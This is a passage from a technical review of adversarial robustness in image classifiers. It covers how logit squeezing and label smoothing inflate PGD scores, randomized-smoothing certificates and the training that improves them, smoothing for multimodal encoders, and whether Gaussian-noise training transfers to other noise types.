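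Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that this can explain much of the apparent benefit of noise with score penalties. Following Kannan and colleagues, they trained their own networks with noise of σ = 0.5 on MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10. Plots of the loss around test images showed many local maxima. They then attacked 1,000 test images with PGD in three ways: with the usual settings, with more and larger steps, and with those steps plus many random starting points (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10).

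| Network | Usual PGD | Larger and more steps | Many starts as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, noise and logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, noise and clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
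| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

(The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual one.)

On CIFAR-10, squeezing appeared to beat adversarial training by 11 points with the usual settings, but it was 5 points behind against the strongest attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the same attack reduced accuracy from 12.8% to 0.8% with squeezing and from 12.2% to 0.7% with clean logit pairing, compared with 0.4% for a standard network under that attack.

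The MNIST attack used up to two million gradient calculations per image. A later test gave a similar result with much less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced the attack of that name, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop it. On the networks that Mosbach and colleagues had released, a single run with at most 20,000 tries per image reduced accuracy to 2.6% on MNIST and 7.2% on CIFAR-10 for logit squeezing, and to 6.1% and 0.2% for clean logit pairing.

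Adversarial logit pairing had mixed results. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy with it on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the network released with the paper for up to 1,000 steps and measured 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their figure came from other networks, which they had not released. On MNIST, however, Mosbach and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of any version of adversarial logit pairing below 85.7%. Unlike squeezing and clean pairing, adversarial logit pairing includes a search for damaging perturbations during training.

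### Label smoothing and misleading gradients

Mosbach and colleagues did not test label smoothing, the other penalty that Shafahi and colleagues combined with noise. Later work shows that label smoothing can also make accuracy under PGD overstate a network's robustness. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with α = 0.9 and no noise. At a budget of 8/255, the network scored 74.8% against 20-step PGD, compared with 51.2% for an adversarially trained network. An attack that chose more varied starting points reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15%. Perturbations computed on a standard network reduced it to 8.2%, while the adversarially trained network scored 85.2% against the same perturbations.

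*Imbalanced Gradients* offers an explanation for such results. Label smoothing pushes the scores of all the wrong classes towards the same value, which shrinks their slopes. The slope of the correct class's score then dominates the gradient and can lead an attack in a poor direction. The paper's attack avoids this by working on one score at a time for its first steps, then on the difference between them. Adding label smoothing with α = 0.5 to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but left accuracy under the paper's attack almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 44.7% without smoothing.

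*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately combined one-step adversarial training with label smoothing and larger random starting perturbations to show how such a mixture can block an attack and inflate the measured robustness.

These experiments do not include the Gaussian noise that Shafahi and colleagues used. The networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained with label smoothing but no noise also behaved differently, scoring 0% on MNIST even against ordinary PGD. Still, the experiments mean that a high PGD score for a network trained with label smoothing, with or without noise, is weak evidence of robustness.

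### What remains of the CIFAR-10 result

Shafahi and colleagues checked whether a distorted loss was making their CIFAR-10 network look more robust than it was. When they let the attacker change pixels without limit, accuracy fell to 0%. Repeating PGD from nine random starting points lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%. They also plotted the loss around eight test images and found it smooth in random directions and along the attack's direction.

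The success of the unlimited attack rules out only the most extreme failure, in which the gradient doesn't help the attacker at all. With no limit on the changes, the attacker can replace the picture entirely, so small local maxima near the original image hardly matter. A network that withstands this attack certainly has a misleading gradient, but even when the attack succeeds, PGD may still miss many errors within the usual limit.

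Nine starting points are also too few. If one run in a thousand finds the error near some image, nine runs find it less than 1% of the time, while 10,000 runs almost always do. Mosbach and colleagues saw MNIST images like this, where the attack succeeded only from a good starting point. The plots are better evidence, since they did see distortions in similar plots of their networks. But eight images are a small sample, and a plot along two directions out of 3,072 can easily miss a local maximum.

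Mosbach and colleagues' results do not directly refute Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, because Mosbach and colleagues used a much weaker penalty (0.25 against 10) and half as much noise, and allowed the attacker twice the budget. The two groups' MNIST experiments are much more alike. Shafahi and colleagues' network with β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 scored 72.4% against 40-step PGD, and Mosbach and colleagues' comparable network scored 70.6% before stronger attacks reduced it to 5.0%. The high MNIST figures for noise with squeezing are therefore probably due almost entirely to weak attacks.

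For CIFAR-10, 40.9% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of starting points separately, but not together. They also report no larger step sizes for this network at the usual budget. The true figure could be a little below 40.9% or close to zero. Either way, the claim that noise with squeezing matches adversarial training fails, even on their own numbers.

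They also stress that their network is about 3 points more accurate under black-box attacks than an adversarially trained one. But it is also about 3 points more accurate on clean images, which may fully explain the difference. The network takes little compute to train and reaches 90.5% accuracy on clean images, and these advantages do not depend on the strength of any attack.

AutoAttack would be a natural test for such networks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a set of four attacks, made up of two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the Square attack. The Square attack alone would have revealed the weakness of the networks of Mosbach and colleagues.

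Later work has kept the penalties but often dropped the noise. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines them with adversarial training, on the grounds that adversarial perturbations are the worst noise a network can meet. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) hides parts of the input and penalises the spread of the scores as an alternative to adversarial training. Against a self-adjusting version of PGD, its ResNet-18 came close to the 42.3% accuracy of an adversarially trained network. The same method reached 28.4% and 15.9% with two other network designs.

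## Voting over noisy copies: when noise training gives a guarantee

Testing a network with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. Randomized smoothing changes how the classifier answers in order to get a lower limit. It adds different Gaussian noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. One can then calculate a radius around the image within which no perturbation changes the result of this vote.

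Lecuyer and colleagues derived the first such radius from the theory of data privacy, and other groups then enlarged it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest ℓ2 radius that anyone can prove from the label probabilities alone.

### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
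2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, calculate p₁, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate label. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p₁ is above one half, calculate the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the candidate won among the first 100 partly by luck. The radius is

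R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −2.33, and R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 0.58 can change the vote.

In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p₂ to 1 − p₁, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). This is the flat-boundary formula with an error rate in noise of 1 − p₁. It only estimates the distance for a single prediction, but it guarantees a minimum distance for the vote.

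The proof considers what a perturbation δ does to the noisy copies: it shifts them all by δ. Many different classifiers would give the winning label to a share p₁ of the original copies. Among them, the one that loses the most votes after the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. With two classes, its share of correct votes after the shift is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

In the example, the share falls from 99% to 87% for a perturbation of length 0.3, to 63% for 0.5, and to 50% for 0.58. No network with the same p₁ can do worse, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network's design or the shape of its boundary.

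A particular network's vote can be robust far beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose vote is the same for every input, although its certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily small.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single prediction by the same network. The thin region of error described earlier begins 0.05 from an image and extends only 0.02 to either side in ten other directions. An attacker who moves the image into this region makes the network's single prediction wrong. But at σ = 0.1, at most about one in 100 million noisy copies of the moved image lands in the region, so the vote hardly changes. Such regions remain after noise training because noisy training images also almost never land in them.

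### What noise training contributes

The theorem holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies most noisy copies correctly. Cohen and colleagues note that at moderately high σ, the distribution of noisy images barely overlaps that of clean ones, so there is no reason to expect a network with standard training to label noisy images correctly. A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. For example, a network that labeled every noisy image a frog would get the largest possible radius on every image. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the vote is correct and provably stable at the stated radius.

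Noise training suits the vote much better than it suits single predictions. Let q be the probability the network assigns to the correct label on a noisy copy. Noise training minimises the average of −log q, which is at least −log of the average q. Reducing the training loss therefore raises a lower bound on the average q, and the average q is a smooth substitute for the share of correct votes.

Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 at each of four noise levels and used the same σ for the vote as for training. The table gives certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii. Accuracy at radius 0 is ordinary accuracy on clean images.

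| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. The zeros come from the limited number of votes. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p₁ is only 0.99993, so the radius is about 3.8σ. That is 0.46 for σ = 0.12, just short of 0.5. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

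### Better training for the vote

Several groups kept the voting procedure but changed how the classifier is trained. The setting that allows comparison of the most methods is CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, where plain noise training reached 43% certified accuracy.

Stability training, an early alternative to plain noise training, penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and noisy images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, found that it gave clearly higher certified accuracy than plain noise training. They certified 65.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, but at a radius of only about 0.14 and with an older, looser formula, so the figure is not comparable with the 43%. The guarantee comes from the noise they add at test time, and they say that stability training alone does not make a network robust to attacks.

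Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, applied adversarial training to the vote itself. At each training step, they drew one to eight noise patterns, averaged the network's probabilities over them, and searched for the perturbation that most lowered the average probability of the correct label. They then trained the network on the perturbed image with the same noise patterns added.

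It matters whether an attacker averages over the noisy copies before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. Lowering 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 1.15 but leaves the average probability at about 0.45. An attacker can therefore raise the average loss by changing copies that the network already misclassifies, which doesn't affect the vote. To lower the average probability much, the attacker has to change copies that the network still classifies correctly.

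This training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Salman and colleagues picked the best network for each radius from up to 640 combinations of settings, which slightly favours their method. But with 10,000 test images, similar networks differ by chance by around one point, so this selection cannot explain a 15-point gain. Ordinary adversarial training, without noise in the attack, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy because it improves single predictions but does not train the network to classify noisy copies.

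Salman and colleagues also compared their results with those of Carmon and colleagues (2019), who combined stability training with extra unlabelled images. At a radius of 0.435, Carmon and colleagues certified 63.8% of test images, with 80.7% accuracy on clean images. Salman and colleagues' best network certified 68.2%, with 86.2% accuracy on clean images.

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and trains only a denoiser on noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts the denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and takes the vote over the combined system. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures.

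| Method, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain noise training | 66% | 43% |
| Adversarial training of the vote | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| The same with extra data | 80.1% | 63.4% |
| Purpose-built denoiser, ordinary classifier | 62.0% | 41.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on CIFAR-10 only | 83.8% | 55.7% |
| The same, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 85.9% | 63.8% |
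| Diffusion denoiser, classifier with extra data | 88.1% | 63.0% |
| The same, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 91.2% | 65.5% |

The diffusion denoiser raises certified accuracy by more than 20 points over plain noise training and keeps much more accuracy on clean images. Most of the gain in certified accuracy does not need extra data. The advantage shrinks or disappears at larger radii, which need stronger noise. At radius 1.0, the best diffusion system certified 36.4% of test images, compared with 38.3% for adversarial training of the vote without extra data. On ImageNet, the diffusion system certified 71.1% at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues, but its 13.1% at radius 3.0 was only a point above their result. Carlini and colleagues suspect that in very strong noise the diffusion model adds details from another class.

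They also tested why diffusion models beat purpose-built denoisers, and found that the range of noise levels in training mattered a great deal. With a diffusion model trained only at σ = 0.5 as the denoiser, an ordinary classifier got 60.1% of images right at that noise level but only 14.5% at σ = 0.25. With one trained on the usual wide range of levels, it got 72.3% and 85.5%. The drop at σ = 0.25 is a far more extreme case of σ-overfitting than Kireev and colleagues found in classifiers. Training on many levels also improved accuracy at σ = 0.5 itself, so a mixture of noise levels can be better even when the test noise is known exactly.

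### When training noise helps or hurts the vote

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, found that whether noise training improves the vote depends on the interference distance, roughly the distance between separate regions of the same class. They studied two-class problems and measured the vote's error on clean images, which limits certified accuracy but does not determine it.

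A one-dimensional example similar to theirs shows why. Suppose class A covers the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 5, class B covers everything else, and test points are spread evenly from 0 to 5. The vote uses noise spread evenly over a window 9 units wide. If the classifier has learned the classes perfectly, it labels at most 4 of those 9 units as A, so the vote always returns B and is wrong for 80% of test points.

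Suppose we now train the classifier with noise from a window 3 units wide. It learns the majority class in each window, which fills the gap between 2 and 3 with A, so it answers A everywhere from 0 to 5. A then wins the vote throughout that range, and only the points in the gap (20%) are wrong. If the gap had been 2 units wide, the training noise would not have filled it, and the vote would have stayed at B.

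When regions are far apart, noise training can't fill the gaps between them and can only do harm. Pal and Sulam proved this for spherical regions, where training on noise shrinks each region and the vote then shrinks it further. The theory assumes that training finds the best possible classifier. Real networks can give arbitrary answers on unfamiliar noisy images, and the theory leaves out this main practical reason for noise training.

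In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training with some noise reduced the vote's error at every noise level tested in the vote, but the best training level often differed from the vote's level. Cohen and colleagues had found that, for a vote at σ = 0.5, training at a different level lowered certified accuracy, and that too little training noise seemed worse than too much. Both results can hold, because the training level that gives the fewest errors on clean images need not give the largest margins in the vote.

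*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) describes noise training as reducing the set of functions that a network can fit to the training data. The vote becomes more robust and its test accuracy comes closer to its training accuracy, but it can no longer represent some fine distinctions between classes. The paper attributes these effects to the noise in training, not to the vote, based on experiments with random labels.

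### The cost of a certificate

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so the full CIFAR-10 test set needs about 42 hours on one graphics card. Adding a diffusion denoiser makes certification slower. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second on a much faster card, so an image that needs 100,000 copies takes two minutes.

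Prediction without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet vote took 0.15 seconds and was right on 65% of images, but it abstained on 12% because the result was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker using a perturbation slightly shorter than R cannot make another label win a vote over unlimited copies, but may bring the result close enough to a tie that a vote over few copies usually abstains.

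The guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ perturbations because an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At radius 1.75, Cohen and colleagues certified 10% of test images, and Salman and colleagues certified 25%. On ImageNet, the same budget requires a radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 copies would require σ of at least 3.2, and the vote's accuracy on clean images was already down to 44% at σ = 1.

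Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height doubles the certified ℓ2 radius. The larger image can take twice the noise at the same accuracy, because averaging each square of four pixels halves the noise. The ℓ∞ radius that follows from the ℓ2 radius stays the same, because it is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which also doubles.

### Ensembles and multimodal models

The theorem holds for any classifier, including an ensemble, which is a group of networks whose outputs are combined. An ensemble method from 2021 certified 60.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5, according to the comparison by Carlini and colleagues. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) give each network in the ensemble its own training noise level, between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base value. One version weights each network's output by that network's certified accuracy on separate images.

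Sadig and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They also use noise to hide useful gradients from attackers. This may defeat some attacks, but it doesn't strengthen a certificate, which already holds against an attacker who knows the whole system. An ensemble of five networks needs 500,000 network runs to certify an image with 100,000 noisy copies.

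Voting on labels does not work directly for multimodal models, which accept images or audio along with text and often answer in whole sentences. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, therefore certify the encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. They average the features over noisy copies and measure agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If c is the average similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image, let S = (1 + c)/2. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, the similarity between the averaged features of the attacked image and the original features of the clean one is at least

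2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, an encoder with c = 0.9 has a guaranteed similarity of 0.48. An encoder with c = 0.5 has no guarantee at all.

Noise training again makes the guarantee useful. Xia and colleagues note that encoders trained without Gaussian noise generally have low scores, and that retraining a large multimodal model would be expensive. They instead leave the model unchanged and train a small denoiser in front of the encoder and a small network behind it that makes the features more stable in noise. The guarantee extends to tasks that compare features by cosine similarity, such as matching images to captions. It does not certify a written answer, because a language model could still respond differently to two similar sets of features. Xia and colleagues also mention earlier work on related models that adapts the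 text prompts to specialised domains or reuses earlier results to save computation.

Voting can also make attacks on multimodal models less successful without giving any guarantee. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs a model on an image and nine noisy copies of it, sorts the ten written answers into two groups by meaning, and returns a typical answer from the larger group. With noise of σ = 0.1, the success rate of adversarial images designed to provoke harmful answers fell from 41.4% to 23.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available model. The method needs no training on noise, but ten copies are far too few for a useful guarantee. Even for an ordinary classifier, ten identical votes at 99.9% confidence would give p₁ = 0.501 and a radius of 0.0003.

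## Whether robustness to one kind of noise carries over to others

In randomized smoothing, the program adds the noise, so training noise and test noise match. Elsewhere, noise comes from camera sensors, transmission errors and image processing, and is rarely exactly Gaussian. Gaussian noise augmentation is therefore much more useful if it also protects against other kinds of noise. An influential early experiment found almost no transfer between two simple kinds of noise, but most later experiments have found a good deal, at least when the noise affects each pixel independently.

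### Five kinds of noise

Uniform noise adds a number drawn evenly from −a to a. Salt-and-pepper noise picks a share p of the pixels at random and turns each one black or white. It is a form of impulse noise, the name the corruption benchmarks use. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor. If a white pixel collects λ photons on average, a pixel of value x collects a number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λx. Dividing that number by λ gives the noisy value. Speckle noise adds x·z, where z is a Gaussian draw, so it is strongest in bright areas.

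The settings in this table give all five the same root-mean-square change at a white pixel, ignoring clipping:

| Noise | Setting | Change at x = 1 | Change at x = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Uniform | a = 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shot | λ = 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Speckle | σ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Salt-and-pepper | p = 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Gaussian and uniform noise of equal variance would affect a linear classifier almost identically. Noise z changes the classifier's output by w·z, a sum of thousands of small independent terms. This sum is close to normally distributed however each term is distributed, so only the variance matters. Salt-and-pepper noise differs more from Gaussian noise because it changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest intact. It also lowers contrast, so that at p = 0.2 a black pixel averages 0.1 and a white one 0.9.

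The kind of noise can matter a great deal to real networks, which are not linear. *HOLE* (2025) reports tests of two CIFAR-10 classifiers. A ResNet-50 with 89.5% accuracy on clean images scored 63.0% in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 and 59.0% in speckle noise, but only 10.0%, which is chance, in salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, scored 91.5% in Gaussian noise, 94.5% in speckle noise and 62.0% in salt-and-pepper noise. Salt-and-pepper noise was harder partly because it was stronger, with a root-mean-square change of at least 0.16, compared with σ = 0.1 for the Gaussian noise. But speckle noise was harder than Gaussian noise for the ResNet and easier for the transformer, so no single ranking of noises by difficulty holds for both networks.

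### Networks that failed on unfamiliar noise

For *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each of nine networks trained for 100 epochs on one kind of image: colour, greyscale, or one of seven distortions that included uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. The strength of the distortion varied from image to image; for salt-and-pepper noise, each pixel's chance of turning black or white ranged from 0 to 95%. Other networks trained for 200 epochs on two kinds of image, or on every kind but one.

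The table shows accuracy on clean colour images, on uniform noise with a = 0.35, and on salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.2. Chance accuracy is 6.25%.

| Training images | Clean colour | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean colour | 96.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform noise | 8.1% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Half clean colour, half uniform noise | 97.9% | 84.6% | 6.2% |
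| Half uniform, half salt-and-pepper noise | 10.2% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| All kinds except salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% |
| All kinds except uniform noise | 95.5% | 11.0% | 78.6% |

The network trained only on uniform noise easily beat human observers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and classified 45.6% correctly in the same noise. But it did no better than guessing on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two noises look much alike to people. The network trained only on salt-and-pepper noise got just 10.2% right on uniform noise. Networks trained on every distortion except the noise they were tested on did little better, scoring between 11% and 14%.

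Neither noise is hard to learn, since one network learned both. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that salt-and-pepper noise is also easy to learn on CIFAR-10. A network trained on clean images scored about 25% under this noise at p = 0.2, and adding the noise to 10 to 20% of the training images raised the score to about 91%.

### Evidence that robustness does carry over

Ford and colleagues got a very different result with Gaussian noise. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with σ up to 0.1, improved from 59.3% to 91.8% accuracy on shot noise and from 53.3% to 81.5% on impulse noise, although it had trained on neither. Its errors fell by about 80% on shot noise and 60% on impulse noise.

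Robustness to impulse noise may have improved less because impulse noise is stronger. Kireev and colleagues measured how far each corruption in CIFAR-10-C moves an image, and found average ℓ2 distances of 1.7 to 5.1 for shot noise and 3.1 to 8.2 for impulse noise, depending on severity. Ford and colleagues trained on noise with ℓ2 lengths up to about 5.5, which covers the whole range for shot noise but not the strongest impulse noise.

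On ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues measured tolerance by drawing a random noise pattern and making it stronger until the network erred. Training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 raised the median length of the noise at the first error from 39.1 to 74.9 for uniform noise, almost the same rise as for Gaussian noise. The argument about sums of many small terms predicts this match. The result shows transfer from Gaussian to uniform noise but does not show the reverse.

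Their ImageNet-C results extend this to shot and impulse noise. The last column is average accuracy on the twelve corruptions that are not noise:

| Noise used in fine-tuning | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Not noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29% | 27% | 24% | 42.3% |
| Speckle | 55% | 58% | 49% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 58% | 59% | 57% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian, five levels from 0.08 to 0.38 | 67% | 65% | 64% | 45.2% |
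| Learned noise | 65% | 66% | 64% | 47.7% |

When trained on Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the network did about as well on shot and impulse noise as on Gaussian noise. Training on speckle noise is an even cleaner test, because speckle noise is not among the benchmark's fifteen corruptions. It roughly doubled accuracy on all three of the benchmark's noise types (Gaussian, shot and impulse).

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, partly aimed to recheck the failure that Geirhos and colleagues had reported. They fine-tuned VGG-19, an older network already trained on ImageNet, on a mixture of clean images and images in Gaussian noise, then tested it on salt-and-pepper noise made by the method of Geirhos and colleagues. The fine-tuned network generalised well and clearly outperformed the standard one.

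### Why the results conflict

Rusak and colleagues point to noise strength, saying that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise than their own. The noise was stronger than its standard deviation suggests, because Geirhos and colleagues converted each picture to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. At a = 0.35, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.20, but relative to the picture it is like noise of σ = 0.67 on a full-contrast image. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.38.

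But Jang and colleagues found transfer with noise of the same relative strength. They mixed each picture, weighted 0.2, with a noise image, weighted 0.8. The noise image had a standard deviation of one sixth of the pixel range, so the mixture had noise of 0.13 on a picture with 20% contrast, equivalent to σ = 0.67 at full contrast. Noise this strong therefore does not rule out transfer. Noise strength may still contribute to the difference between the two studies' results, because Geirhos and colleagues trained on a range of strengths that went higher.

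The same comparison makes greyscale and low contrast a less likely explanation for why robustness did not carry over in the results of Geirhos and colleagues, because Jang and colleagues also trained on low-contrast greyscale pictures. Low contrast does seem to explain why the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on a single kind of noise failed on clean images. Their network trained on uniform noise got 9.8% of clean greyscale images right at full contrast but 29.0% at only 5% contrast, so it had adapted to faint pictures. A direct test would repeat the uniform-noise training at full contrast, which none of these studies did.

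Clean training images are another possible explanation, since both Rusak and colleagues and Jang and colleagues included them, but Geirhos and colleagues' results contradict it. Their network trained half on clean colour images and half on uniform noise got 97.9% on clean images but was still at chance on salt-and-pepper noise. Their networks trained on every image type except one kind of noise also saw clean images, and did little better on the noise left out.

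The effect of fine-tuning is harder to judge. Rusak and colleagues and Jang and colleagues started from finished networks, which had already learned many ways to recognise objects before they were trained on noise. Geirhos and colleagues started from random weights and used about a fifth of ImageNet's images. Rusak and colleagues also tried random weights and got worse results, but they do not report the results for each kind of noise separately. Starting from a finished network is not always necessary, because Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with noise for all 200 epochs, and it performed well on shot and impulse noise. Starting from a finished network might matter more when the noise hides most of the picture.

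The type of network does not explain the chance-level scores on unfamiliar noise, because Rusak and colleagues also used a ResNet-50. According to Jang and colleagues, the earlier study trained and tested its networks on the same photographs. That could inflate a specialist's score on familiar noise, but it would not lower the score on unfamiliar noise to chance.

The remaining possible explanation is the training noise itself. All the successful experiments trained networks on Gaussian noise or on speckle noise, which is Gaussian noise scaled by brightness. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise may each let a network learn a shortcut that fails on other noise. Salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.2 leaves four fifths of the pixels intact, so a network can learn to ignore black and white pixels and read the rest. That strategy would fail on uniform noise, which changes almost every pixel.

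Uniform noise also allows a shortcut, because its magnitude never exceeds a fixed bound, a. In a flat patch of 25 pixels, the midpoint between the highest and lowest values estimates the true brightness with less than half the error of the average. But if a single pixel turns black or white, the midpoint is badly wrong. For Gaussian noise the average is the best estimate, and averaging also works reasonably well on most other noise. These differences would explain the whole pattern, but this explanation is conjecture. Testing it would require training networks on uniform, salt-and-pepper and Gaussian noise at matched strengths, with everything else the same.

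### Noise that links neighbouring pixels

If noise-trained networks work by averaging, they should do worse when neighbouring pixels share the same noise. Jang and colleagues tested this with Fourier phase-scrambled noise, which has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as ordinary photographs but with the positions scrambled, so it looks like cloud. Training on Gaussian noise improved performance on Gaussian noise, but training on either kind of noise did not help with the other. A network trained on both kinds could handle both.

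Standard networks did worse on images with independent Gaussian noise than on images with cloudy noise, while people showed the opposite pattern. To get half of the images right, the networks needed the picture to make up 54% of the mixture in Gaussian noise and 45% in cloudy noise, while people needed 26% and 32%. After training on both kinds of noise, VGG-19 also did better in Gaussian noise than in cloudy noise, and it outperformed all 20 human observers on both.

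Jang and colleagues also compared each layer's activity for a clean image and for its noisy copy. The disturbance grew from layer to layer in the standard network, but in the noise-trained network the disturbance from Gaussian noise shrank in later layers, as it would if each layer averaged over a wider area. Cloudy noise disturbed all layers of the noise-trained network about equally. Training hardly changed the first few layers' tolerance of noise, so the network had not simply learned to blur the image at the start.

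JPEG compression is a milder way of linking neighbouring pixels, and it can have a surprisingly large effect. The method splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. This discards some of the noise and spreads the rest over neighbouring pixels. Saving a noisy ImageNet picture this way barely changes how it looks, but it removed most of the benefit that Ford and colleagues got from noise training:

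| Gaussian noise on ImageNet, Inception v3 | Standard training | Noise training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford and colleagues, uncompressed | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Ford and colleagues, saved as JPEG | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Rusak and colleagues, saved as JPEG | 42.0% | 60.8% |

Compression cut the gain from noise training from 27 points to 4. This is itself a failure of transfer, from Gaussian noise to the same noise after light, familiar processing. Gains on shot and impulse noise were similarly small on the compressed files, at 4.5 and 3 points. CIFAR-10-C stores its images without compression, which may be one reason Ford and colleagues saw so much more transfer there.

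Noise training is not always this fragile, as the last row of the table shows. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of network with σ = 0.4 and gained 19 points on the compressed Gaussian noise, 19 on shot noise and 21 on impulse noise. So the architecture does not explain the difference between the two groups, though their other training settings might. The two standard networks also scored differently, with 38% and 57% on pixelated images, for example, so something besides the noise differed between the experiments.

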